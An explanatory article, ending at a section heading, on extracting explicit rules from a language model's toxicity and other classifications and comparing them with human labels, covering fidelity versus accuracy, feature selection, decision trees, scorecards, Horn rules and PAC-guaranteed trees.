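# Extracting the Rules Behind a Language Model's Classifications and Comparing Them with Human Labels

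## The model's labels, the rule behind them and the human labels

Rule extraction means using a classifier's decisions to work out an explicit rule that leads to the same decisions. Here the classifier is a language model. A user gives it a text and a set of classes, such as toxic and not toxic, and it returns one of the classes without the rule behind the label. The labels may still follow a pattern. With enough of them, a researcher can try to write the pattern down as a rule, test the rule on new texts, and then see where its labels differ from human labels for the same texts.

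The source model f is the language model whose classifications a researcher wants to explain, and f(x) is the label it gives to a text x. The prompt and settings count as part of f, because the same model may label differently when the prompt defines toxicity differently. The implicit rule is the regularity by which f assigns its labels, whether or not the model or anyone else has stated it. The extracted rule g is an explicit rule or set of rules that the researcher builds to reproduce f's labels. A very simple g would be "toxic if the comment contains an insult", where "contains an insult" is a feature. The human standard h consists of the labels that people give to the same texts. People disagree about what is toxic, so h is a point of comparison that may itself be wrong in places.

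The word "discrimination", which is common in this field, here means telling classes apart, as it usually does in statistics and psychology. A doctor discriminates in this sense between two illnesses with similar symptoms. An extracted rule may also reveal discrimination in the everyday sense, the unfair treatment of a group. For example, a model might be more likely to label a comment toxic because it mentions a religion. Most of what a rule refers to, however, will have nothing to do with social groups.

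### What an agreement score leaves open

Language models now do a lot of classification that used to require trained people. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) lists some of the uses: platforms use them to flag harmful posts, social scientists to code interviews and survey answers, and AI developers to grade the output of other models (known as LLM-as-a-judge). The usual check is to have people label a sample too and report how often their labels match the model's. Two models could both match 85% of the time even though one misses veiled insults and the other flags harmless remarks about religion. The match rate doesn't distinguish these failures, which a platform would want to handle quite differently.

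The definition of toxicity that a user writes into the prompt may not be the rule the model applies. Definitions differ between settings. "You are awful at this" could count as toxic in an online game, where it disrupts play, but not as hate speech, since it targets no protected group. A model has met many such definitions in training and may lean towards one of them. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this on nine models released between 2023 and 2025, including Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the answer came in meaning to the official definition of each of six datasets. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, models tended to label better when their explanation was closer to the official definition (a partial correlation of +0.41,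 after allowing for differences between the datasets).

They also looked at the texts that a model got wrong when the prompt named only the task. Adding definitions, examples or automatically tuned prompts corrected 34.8% of these errors. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the human labels rather than failures to follow the prompt. When the researchers supplied a definition that was too narrow, the models flagged fewer texts but reported about as much confidence as before. The written definition therefore influences the labels but doesn't fully determine them, so a reader of the prompt cannot tell which rule the model applied.

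Asking several models and trusting them where they agree does not solve the problem. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, graded answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three human raters graded each answer. On whether the language was acceptable, the models' scores correlated with one another at 0.356 and the human raters' at 0.357, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.207. The models evidently shared some standard of their own. On whether the answer met the constraints of the task, which is easier to check, the correlation between models and people rose to 0.418, against 0.474 among people, so the gap is widest where the judgement is most subjective. These correlations establish that the models' standard differs from the human one, but they don't describe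 what the models' standard is.

A rule in words can supply the description and give people something to act on. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge model that labels the question "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" harmful. If the model does this because the text asks how to make a weapon, regardless of the video-game setting, the criterion is too broad and its owner can exclude fictional contexts. One such case could be an accident, but a rule extracted from many decisions would show whether the model generally treats fiction this way.

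### Fidelity, agreement and accuracy

Each pair among f, g and h gives one measure. All three are shares of the inputs in some test set.

| Measure | What it compares | Share of inputs on which |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | extracted rule and source model | g(x) = f(x) |
| Agreement | source model and human standard | f(x) = h(x) |
| Accuracy of the rule | extracted rule and human standard | g(x) = h(x) |

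Research on neural networks uses fidelity and accuracy in much the same way. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) defines accuracy by comparison with the true answers. For toxicity there may be no true answer apart from what people say, so a rule's accuracy here means only how well it matches the human labels.

It is tempting to think that if the rule is close to the model, and the model is close to people, the rule must be just as close to people. With only two classes one can work out how far this holds. Let a be the share of inputs on which g and f differ, b the share on which f and h differ, and c the share on which both of these happen together. On the inputs in c, the rule has departed from a label that people had also rejected. Since only one other label exists, the rule and the people have landed on the same one. The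 rule therefore differs from people on this share of the inputs:

a + b − 2c

If fidelity is 90% and agreement is 80%, then a is 10%, b is 20%, and the overlap c can be anything from 0 to 10%. The rule's accuracy can therefore be anything from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of its departures from the model fall on cases where the model disagrees with people. In general, any two of the measures limit the third but do not determine it. With three or more classes the formula fails, because g, f and h can give three different labels. A perfect score is an exception. If a rule has 100% fidelity, its accuracy equals the model's agreement, so it will predict human labels badly when people often disagree with the model.

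Rules extracted from real networks show the same loose relation between fidelity and accuracy. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used the answers of small neural networks to build decision trees, which are rules in the form of branching questions. One task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network classified 90.6% of the test examples correctly and the tree 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%, so the tree matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network. By the formula above, the tree must have been right where the network was wrong on between 5% and 6% of the examples. On a heart-disease task, the tree's fidelity (94.1%) was higher than its accuracy (81.8%).

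Something similar happens with language models. Gajcin and colleagues extracted a set of rules from Granite Guardian 3.2, a five-billion-parameter model that screens for harmful content. On one of their seven datasets, the rules performed at least as well as the model but reproduced only 74% of its decisions. Someone who saw only the performance figure might well think the rules describe the model well.

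A researcher has to choose whether to raise fidelity or accuracy, because on an input where the model and people differ, the rule can match only one of them, and a gain in fidelity lowers accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and traced it to a confusion of two goals. Some researchers want a good, readable classifier and use the network to get one, so accuracy is the right measure for them. Craven and Shavlik's trees served that goal well. On the heart-disease task, the tree taken from the network was about eleven points more accurate than one that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data, which reached 71.0%. Other researchers want to know what the network does, and for them the right measure is fidelity.

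Comparing a model with people falls under the second goal. The extracted rule has to reproduce the model's labels even where people would call them mistakes, because the comparison is meant to find those cases. If the rule were closer to the human labels than the model's own labels are, the model would seem to agree with people more than it does.

### From clinical judgement to neural networks

Psychologists used this method on human experts before researchers applied it to language models. In the 1950s and 1960s, they faced the same problem with experts who could make a diagnosis from a patient's file but could not reliably say how they had weighed the information. Kenneth Hammond adopted his teacher Egon Brunswik's lens model, which relates a person's judgements to the cues the person sees and to the facts those cues indicate. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions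 to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe this work as the precursor of much of what psychologists later called "policy capturing".

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes how to model a judge's ratings with regression. The judge rates a number of people from a fixed list of scores, and the researcher finds the weighted sum of those scores that best predicts the ratings. In one example, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained at length that he looked for patterns among them. A weighted sum of the scales predicted his ratings with a correlation of 0.91. A more elaborate formula, which Hoffman built from the psychologist's explanation, did no better, at 0.88. Hoffman warned against concluding much from this one judge, but the case is an early example of a stated rule that predicted no better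 than a simpler one fitted to the decisions.

Hoffman cautioned that a formula can predict a judge's decisions without showing how the judge makes them. If two different formulas give the same result for every input, successful predictions cannot show which one the judge "uses". He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. Similarly, a rule extracted from a language model can describe the model's labels correctly even if the model produced them by a different computation.

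*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) then tested whether the formula could replace the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged whether 861 patients were more likely to be psychotic or neurotic, using the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's judgements. Although the regressions were fitted without the patients' actual diagnoses, the typical regression correlated with those diagnoses at 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist's judgements. In the letters used above, g was closer to h than f was. Goldberg's explanation was that people judge the same case differently from one time to the next, and the formula removes this random error. The averaged judgements of all 29 psychologists, in which much of the error had already cancelled out, support this explanation. They correlated with the diagnoses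 at 0.35, slightly above the 0.33 for the regression fitted to them.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in neural networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. The field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had waned, but it has revived in recent years. Some methods derive a rule for each of the network's internal units. Others, called pedagogical, treat the network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik's tree-building method is pedagogical, as is any method for a commercial language model whose owner lets users see only its answers.

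In the older work, Hoffman's judges and Craven and Shavlik's networks received their information as a short list of values, such as test scores or votes in Congress, so a rule could refer to those values directly. A comment on a website, however, is plain text, so someone has to decide which of its properties the rule may mention.

### An invented example: 400 comments

The calculations that follow use a small example with made-up numbers. A researcher collects 400 comments and records whether each one contains an insult and whether it names a social group. The researcher selects the comments so that each of the four combinations of these features has 100, a balance that ordinary comments would not have. A language model labels every comment as toxic or not toxic, and so do people.

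| Contains an insult | Names a social group | Comments | Model says toxic | People say toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| yes | no | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| no | yes | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| no | no | 100 | 2 | 5 |

The counts don't show whether the model and people flagged the same comments, so the example also specifies the overlap. In the first three rows, the model flags every comment that people flag, along with some others. In the last row, the 2 comments it flags are among the 5 that people flag.

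The model and people flag similar numbers of comments in every row except the third, where a comment names a group and insults nobody. There the model flags 40 comments and people flag 10. Naming a group cannot be the model's whole reason, since the model passes 60 other comments in that row. The group's name may decide borderline cases. The flagged comments may also share some property that the two recorded features don't capture, such as an angry tone or a quotation of someone else's slur. The counts don't show which rule the model follows in that row, or whether the people who labelled the comments would accept it.

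## Choosing the inputs and the features a rule can refer to

An extracted rule can refer only to features that a researcher has recorded for each text. If the researcher in the invented example had recorded insults but not group names, the two rows without insults would merge into one, where the model flags 42 of 200 comments and people flag 15. The gap between the model and people would remain, but no rule built from this record could connect it with group names. The choice of features therefore determines which biases a rule can reveal. The choice of texts matters too, because when one feature rarely occurs without another, the researcher can learn little about its separate effect.

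### Words, measurements and concepts

The simplest feature is whether a text contains a particular word or phrase. A computer search can check this, and anyone who repeats the search gets the same answer. Word features are useful when we suspect that a classifier relies on particular terms. *SS-BERT* (2021) recounts earlier findings that words for religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations appeared much more often in toxic comments than in others, and that classifiers therefore probably learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. A rule that can mention such words could reveal this reliance. But a word search ignores how the writer uses the word. It returns the same result whether a slur is an attack, a quotation or a term that members of the group have adopted for themselves.

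A program can also measure properties of the whole text, such as its length or its reading grade, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, used such measures to compare artificial social media posts with real tweets. The typical post had 4.8 letters per word and a reading grade of 4.5, against 4.0 and 3.7 for the tweets. A rule based on these features could state, for example, that a model is more likely to pass long comments than short ones. The measures are as repeatable as a word search but capture even less of the meaning, so "I adore you" and "I abhor you" get identical values. If a rule uses reading grade, the researcher still has to find out whether the model responds to difficulty or to something correlated with it, such as the topic.

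Concepts are properties that someone has to read the text to recognise, such as "threatens a person" or "blames a group for a crime". A language model can propose them and then mark thousands of texts for them cheaply. They can express far more than words or measurements can, but whether a concept is present is now a matter of judgement, and the marking model may have biases of its own. (Gajcin and colleagues' rules use concepts from a method called CLoVE, which a later section explains. Researchers can also read features from a model's internal states, which comes up later with the tests of extracted rules.)

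A concept is of little use if two markers with the same definition mark different texts. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of yes and no marks but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two markers look for sarcasm in 100 comments. Each marks 10 as sarcastic, and 5 of these are the same comments. They agree on 90 comments, the 5 they both mark yes and the 85 they both mark no. Because sarcasm is rare, random marking would already give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.44.

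### Features that restate the label

A clear concept can still explain nothing if it only restates the label it should explain, a fault called label leakage. Suppose a language model marks the 400 comments for "sounds hostile", and its marks fall on exactly the 230 comments that the source model labels toxic. The rule "toxic if it sounds hostile" would have a fidelity of 100%, but it would mention neither insults nor groups. The 40 flagged comments that name a group without insulting anyone would just count as hostile. The risk of leakage is greatest when the same model labels the texts and marks the features, since it can make the same judgement both times.

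In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (May 2026), Wang, Xu and Yang tried to avoid both unclear and leaking features with a procedure called LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD). Their labels came from existing datasets rather than from a language model, but the procedure only needs texts in two classes, so a researcher could run it on a source model's labels.

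One language model (Grok-4-fast-reasoning) proposes the features. It first sees a random group of texts from each class and suggests what distinguishes them. Once this stops helping, it receives pairs of moderately similar texts with opposite labels. Moderate similarity steers the model towards a specific difference that could explain the labels, because near-duplicates would differ only in trivial details and unrelated texts in too many ways.

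Some proposed features are surface patterns that a program can search for, such as "contains a final game score". Others are instructions for a reader, such as how to decide whether a text cites a law without telling a personal story. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-chat apply each definition separately, and the procedure drops the feature if their agreement (kappa) is below 0.70. If the two models err independently and equally often, their error rate is at most (1 − √κ) / 2, which is about 8% at this threshold. A remaining feature must also improve the prediction of labels on new texts when added to the features already in the set. If the set already contains a feature that nearly restates the label, a second such feature fails this test because it improves the prediction very little.

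That last test doesn't exclude the first restatement. Wang and colleagues also defined a limit on the correlation between a feature and the label, but they switched it off to see whether the rest of the procedure would be enough. No accepted feature correlated above 0.59. A limit of 0.60 would be risky for explaining a source model. In the invented example, "contains an insult" correlates with the model's labels at 0.74, so the limit would remove the most important part of the rule, even though "contains an insult" doesn't simply restate "toxic".

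Wang and colleagues tested LFD on ten tasks from seven datasets, with 1,000 texts per task. Four tasks asked whether a news story belonged to a given topic. The other six concerned sarcasm, gaslighting, fake reviews, advertisements, loan applications and consumer complaints. They mainly compared LFD with the Text Bottleneck Model, in which one language model both proposes the concepts and marks the texts for them. Balanced accuracy in the table is the share of texts classified correctly in each class, averaged across classes, so guessing gives 0.5.

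| | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean balanced accuracy over ten tasks | 0.708 | 0.707 |
| Median number of features | 21.5 | 6 |
| Tasks with a feature correlated above 0.60 with the label | 0 | 4 |
| Mean kappa between two language models | 0.97 | about 0.20 |
| Mean kappa between people, sarcasm | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Mean kappa between people, science and technology news | 0.68 | 0.45 |

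The two methods predicted the labels equally well, but the rival method relied partly on leakage, meaning that some of its features gave away the answer. Its concept "mention of athlete or sports team" correlated with the sports label at 0.94 and predicted that label almost as well on its own as the method's full set of concepts did. In the human audit, 38 of the 232 raters judged how far each feature gave away the answer, and they found less leakage in the LFD features on all ten tasks. The other 194 applied the feature definitions to texts from two tasks, with at least three raters per feature, and the human kappas in the table come from their ratings.

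The kappa of 0.97 makes LFD look more reliable than it is, because a computer search gives the same result every time. For five science and technology features that required reading, kappa was 0.75 between the two language models and only 0.39 between people. The models seem to share habits of interpretation that people don't, so it is doubtful that their errors are independent, as the 8% figure assumes. A researcher who wants people to be able to use the rule should have people check the features as well.

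LFD also had low balanced accuracy on four tasks, between 0.565 and 0.605. On fake reviews it reached 0.600, while a method limited to single words reached 0.740, although that method averaged only 0.658 over all ten tasks. Methods that turn a text into unnamed numerical features averaged up to 0.790. Short definitions, or at least the ones these models proposed, evidently don't capture everything that separates the classes. When a rule built from such features fails to match a source model, the problem may therefore be the list of features rather than the way the researcher combined them. The procedure costs $5 to $15 and takes three to ten hours per 1,000 texts.

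### Ordinary samples, balanced sets and matched pairs

An ordinary sample, such as the comments a platform receives in a week, is the most realistic input, but its features tend to occur together. For example, in the comments that *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) analyses, 14.9% of those that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example had collected 400 ordinary comments, in which group names almost always appear alongside insults. The same model would still flag the same percentage of each kind of comment.

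| Contains an insult | Names a social group | Balanced set: model says toxic | Ordinary sample: model says toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| yes | no | 90 of 100 | 36 of 40 |
| no | yes | 40 of 100 | 4 of 10 |
| no | no | 2 of 100 | 5 of 250 |

In the ordinary sample, the model flags 93% of the comments that name a group and 14% of those that don't, but most of this gap comes from the insults. Only ten comments name a group without an insult. The model flags four of them, which is compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 69% (the 95% confidence interval). Flagging 40 out of 100 would narrow that range to between 31% and 50%. Without those ten comments, no method of analysis could recover the effect of naming a group without an insult.

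Researchers can't detect this from fidelity. The rule "toxic if the comment contains an insult" matches the model on 86.5% of the balanced set and on 96% of the ordinary sample. A researcher with only the ordinary sample would probably be satisfied with the rule and not look for a better one.

Rebalancing an ordinary sample helps only if the researcher balances the relevant features. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* draws equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, both among comments that contain identity terms and among those that don't. This removes the correlation between identity terms and the toxic label, but identity terms may still correlate with insults.

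A researcher can instead write texts so that every combination of features occurs equally often, which statisticians call a factorial design. Davidson did this with social media posts that varied in slur (seven options), cursing (two), topic (50), author's identity (50), replies (three) and number of likes (two), for a total of 210,000 posts. No one could judge them all, so 1,854 people each saw 15 random pairs and chose the post more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs. Because the features vary independently, posts with and without cursing should have about the same mix of topics and authors.

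The drawback is that the text is artificial. Davidson's posts came from 50 templates and varied less than real tweets do. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes an older test set of 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms, in which each sentence is meant to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless. If a group name changes the classification only in borderline cases, as it may in the invented example, sentences like these could fail to reveal its effect. A balanced set also can't show how often a dependence matters in practice, so it makes sense to test the final rule on ordinary texts too.

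Pairs of inputs that differ in one feature give the most direct evidence about that feature. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) put the names of seven groups into each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test set for hate speech. Four models labelled the resulting sentences in September 2026. Among the 325 hateful templates, changing the group changed the label in 0.9% of cases for MiniMax M3.1 Flash and in 10.5% for Hy4 Preview. For example, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful, but not the same sentence about women.

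Holding the wording constant can also shrink an apparent bias. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song used only templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 errors were on sentences with slurs that Black speakers use among themselves, and the test set has such sentences for only some groups. But a researcher has to suspect a feature before building pairs to test it. A changed label also doesn't show the rest of the rule, such as why the group name matters in one template and not in another.

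### Repeated queries and reworded prompts

The model's label for a comment may be partly random. In the balanced set, the model flags 40 of the 100 comments that name a group without an insult. It may flag the same 40 on every run, or it may flag each of the 100 with a probability of 40%. In a second run, all 100 labels would repeat in the first case, but only about 52 would in the second (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52). If the labels are random in this way, no extra feature can explain them, and the best rule for these comments would match only about 60 of the 100 labels on average.

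For most models, changing the task design affects the labels more than repeating the same run does. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The task designs differed in whether the model judged one tweet or six at a time, whether it also stated its confidence, and whether it judged the two categories together. Each of the 12 designs was run three times at a temperature (randomness setting) of 1. The median kappa across repeated runs was 0.91, using a version of kappa for more than two raters, though Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent, at 0.19 to 0.80. Between designs, the median kappa fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

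Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions and basic instructions the same throughout. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, instead varied the wording, using 20 prompts with the same meaning. The models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number or a person. Even with the temperature at zero, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. Both are small, older models, so newer ones may vary less. On a fact-checking task, the labels depended less on the wording.

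Liu recommends taking the majority label over several prompts, which made the labels more stable and more accurate. But the prompt is part of f, so a vote over ten prompts is a different classifier from the one a platform runs with a single prompt. To explain the platform's classifier, a researcher should run the platform's own prompt repeatedly and extract the rule from those labels. Rewording the prompt separately tests whether the same rule would still hold if the platform changed its instructions.

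## Fitting trees, rule lists and logical rules to the labels

Once a researcher has a table listing each text's features and the model's label for it, a computer can search for the rule that best reproduces the labels. The researcher must first choose the form of the rule, such as a tree or a list, because each form makes some patterns easy to express and hides or excludes others.

### One split of a decision tree

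A decision tree sorts texts by one question after another, such as whether a comment contains an insult, and gives each text the label at the end of its branch. The algorithm that builds the tree starts with all the texts together and looks for the feature that best separates the two labels. For this it needs a measure of how mixed a group of texts is, called impurity. A common one is binary entropy:

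G(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the group that the model labels toxic. Entropy is 0 if every text in the group has the same label and 1 if the labels are split evenly. In the invented example, the model labels 230 of the 400 comments toxic, so q is 0.575 and the entropy is 0.984. Each feature divides the comments into two groups of 200.

| Feature | Toxic share with it | Entropy | Toxic share without it | Entropy | Average entropy |
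|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an insult | 94% | 0.327 | 21% | 0.741 | 0.534 |
| Names a social group | 69% | 0.893 | 46% | 0.995 | 0.944 |

Splitting by insults lowers the entropy by 0.449 and splitting by group names lowers it by 0.039, so the algorithm splits by insults. Each branch takes the majority label of its comments. This gives the rule "toxic if the comment contains an insult", which has a fidelity of 86.5%.

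The algorithm then repeats the search within each branch. Among the 200 comments without an insult, a split by group names lowers the entropy from 0.741 to 0.556. But the split doesn't change any of the tree's labels. The model labels 60 of the 100 comments that name a group and 98 of the 100 that don't as "not toxic", so both branches get that label. Fidelity stays at 86.5%, and no rule that uses only these two features can do better. A program that removes splits with no effect on the labels would remove this one, which is the only sign in the tree that group names matter. Anyone looking for bias should therefore check the share of comments the model labels toxic at the end of each branch (here 40% and 2%) as well as the branch's label.

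### Rule lists and scorecards

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies to a text decides its label. For example, a list might label a comment toxic if it contains an insult, otherwise toxic if it names a group in an angry tone, and otherwise not toxic. People can read the list from the top and stop at the first rule that applies. They can easily misread a later rule, though, because it covers only the texts that matched no earlier rule. Any tree can become a rule list with one rule for each branch, so the two forms can express the same patterns if a rule may combine several features.

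A logistic scorecard works differently. It gives each feature a number of points, adds them up to a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The scorecard that best fits the model's labels on the 400 comments starts at −3.37, adds 5.43 for an insult and adds 2.91 for a group name. It labels a comment toxic if the score is above zero. A comment that names a group without an insult scores −0.46, which gives it a 39% probability of being labeled toxic, close to the actual 40%. The scorecard assigns the same labels as the tree, but it also shows the effect of group names. It closely resembles the weighted sums that Hoffman fitted to psychologists' ratings.

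The scorecard's weakness is that a group name always adds the same number of points. In the actual counts, naming a group multiplies the odds of a toxic label by about 5 when the comment contains an insult and by about 33 when it doesn't. The scorecard uses a factor of 18 for both, so it understates the effect in comments without an insult, where the model and people differ most. It also can't represent a feature whose effect reverses depending on another feature. Suppose a model labels a review negative if it contains praise and is sarcastic, or if it contains no praise and is sincere. No fixed points for praise and sarcasm can reproduce this. The researcher can add points for the combination, but has to think of it first. A tree can represent the reversal by splitting on one feature and then the other, although an algorithm that picks one split at a time may miss it because neither feature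 helps on its own.

### Letting the algorithm choose the inputs

As a tree grows, each branch has fewer texts left for choosing the next split. In the ordinary sample of comments, only ten named a group without an insult, so a further split of that branch would depend on ten labels. But the model can label any input, so the algorithm can get more labels for branches that have too few. Craven and Shavlik introduced this approach to tree extraction in 1996 with TREPAN, which produced the trees for heart disease and DNA promoters in the first section.

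TREPAN considers at least 1,000 inputs before it chooses a split. If too few real examples reach that point in the tree, it makes up new ones that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, and the network labels them. It also decides which branch n to extend next by estimating where the tree has most fidelity to gain:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. After the first split of the 400 comments, each branch has a reach of 0.5. The insult branch matches the model on 94% of its comments and scores 0.03. The other branch matches on 79% and scores 0.105, so TREPAN would split it first. TREPAN stops splitting a branch once there is high confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there have the same label, and it stops growing the tree at 15 splits. A split can also test for at least two of an insult, a threat and a group name, which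 would take several ordinary splits to express.

Craven and Shavlik's method kept the trees small. On a task of recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, it produced trees with an average of 10 splits that matched the networks on 92.4% of the test examples. A standard algorithm that learned directly from the data needed 155 splits and was slightly less accurate. The networks were tiny by present standards, with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units.

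TREPAN is harder to apply to text. It creates each input by filling in a row of feature values, but a language model needs a comment, so someone has to write one with those features. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately, which can produce combinations that rarely occur. The first studies to apply query methods to language models avoided having to write each input by using a fixed sentence template.

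### Horn rules from BERT and RoBERTa

In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) gave the template "___ was born [period] in [place] and is a [occupation]" to the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models, from 2018 and 2019, predict missing words, and their choice of "he" or "she" for the blank served as the classification.

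They looked for Horn rules. A Horn rule states either that if certain conditions are all true, another is also true, or that certain conditions can't all be true together. An example of the second kind is that "nurse" and "male" can't both be true, which means that the model never writes "he" for a nurse. This rule describes the model's choice of words, not real nurses.

A 1992 algorithm by Dana Angluin and colleagues can learn such rules through two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm asks about a single case, here whether the model's pronoun matches a given gender. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current set of rules is correct and receives a counterexample if not. A language model can't answer equivalence queries, so Blum and colleagues instead compared the rules with the model's answers on a random batch of cases.

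Suppose the model writes "she" for a male nurse in the batch who was born in Africa after 1970, and later for a male nurse born in Europe before 1875. The algorithm keeps only what the two cases share, "male" and "nurse", and queries the model about a male nurse with an unknown birth date and birthplace. If the model writes "she" again, the algorithm can record a rule that leaves out date and place. If a later case contradicts a rule, the algorithm weakens or removes that rule.

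Models don't always follow Horn rules. For example, "Every comment the model flags contains an insult or names a group" isn't a Horn rule, because its conclusion contains an "or". The original algorithm may run forever on a model that follows such a rule. Blum and colleagues proved that their version always stops if its equivalence queries are answered correctly, though it may take exponentially long. The result is the strongest set of Horn rules that hold for all the model's answers, so it omits anything that can only be expressed with an "or" in the conclusion.

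Blum and colleagues capped the equivalence queries at 50, 100 or 200 and ran each setting ten times per model. A run with 200 queries took 12 to 16 hours. At that setting, five rules appeared in every run on all four models. The models didn't write "she" for a priest, mathematician, footballer or banker, and didn't write "he" for a nurse. Most of the reliable rules didn't involve birth date or birthplace. For the two base models, the rules that applied to every date and place excluded "she" from six of the ten occupations but excluded "he" only from nursing. The researchers had picked these ten occupations because an earlier test of 60 showed a clear gender bias in them, so the results don't show how common such bias is across occupations.

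### Trees with a statistical guarantee

Because they limited the number of queries, Blum and colleagues also could not guarantee how closely their rules matched the models. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applies a method that gives such a guarantee to the same four models, using the same template. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard from learning theory. "Approximately" means that the tree differs from the model on at most a share ε of inputs, so its fidelity is at least 1 − ε. "Probably" means that this holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky random sample could mislead the algorithm.

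Ozaki and colleagues derived a formula for the number of labelled inputs, m, that the guarantee requires:

m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| × (k + 1) × ε¹⁻ᵏ / δ) + k] + k

Here |H| is the number of trees the algorithm could choose from, and k is the number of sampled inputs on which the tree may differ from the model (m must also be at least k/ε). With 22 features, they put the number of trees with three splits at 3²², or about 31 billion, which is more than enough for trees this small. They set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1. For a tree that matches the whole sample, k is 0 and the formula gives:

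m ≥ 5 × [22 ln 3 + ln 2] ≈ 124

A sample of 124 inputs can be enough. If a tree differs from the model on more than 20% of inputs, its chance of matching the model on all 124 is below 0.8¹²⁴, about one in a trillion. With 31 billion possible trees, the chance that any such tree matches on all 124 is at most about 3%, below the 10% that δ allows. The usual textbook formula for k = 0, (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ), gives a slightly larger sample size, 133. Allowing ten mismatches raises the requirement to 277 inputs, because a bad tree can then pass more easily. With no mismatches allowed, increasing the number of splits from three to 18 raises it from 124 to 321.

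The guarantee applies only if the algorithm finds a tree with at most k mismatches. In the experiments, trees needed 18 splits to match the whole sample for every model. The template could produce only 360 different sentences, from five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations, so Ozaki and colleagues could also check the trees against all of them. Trees with ten splits, built from 409 random draws with repeats, differed from the models on 0.9% (BERT-large) to 5.6% (RoBERTa-base) of the sentences. The guarantee allowed differences on up to 20%.

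Occupation was the most important feature in these trees, ahead of birth period and place. Ozaki and colleagues counted the most frequent rules across the trees for all four models.

| Rule in the trees | Share of the rules counted |
|---|---|
| nurse: "she" | 50% |
| industrialist: "he" | 18% |
| footballer: "he" | 16% |
| boxer: "he" | 12% |
| fashion designer: "she" | 2% |
| dancer: "she" | 2% |

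This agrees with the Horn rules, in which nursing was also the occupation most firmly tied to women.

A PAC guarantee holds only for the distribution of inputs the researcher sampled, which here is random combinations within one template. It doesn't cover other occupations, such as teacher, or the same occupations in differently worded sentences. Asking for extra examples in one branch, as TREPAN does, would also change the distribution, and Ozaki and colleagues leave open how to adapt the guarantee to this.

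Even for the sampled distribution, the guarantee applies only to average fidelity over all inputs. Comments that name a group without an insult make up 2.5% of the ordinary sample of 400. A rule could therefore have a guaranteed fidelity of 95% over all comments and still give every one of these a different label from the model's. A researcher who wants to know how the model treats these comments needs a separate sample of them and a separate guarantee.

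### Phrases that sway the model

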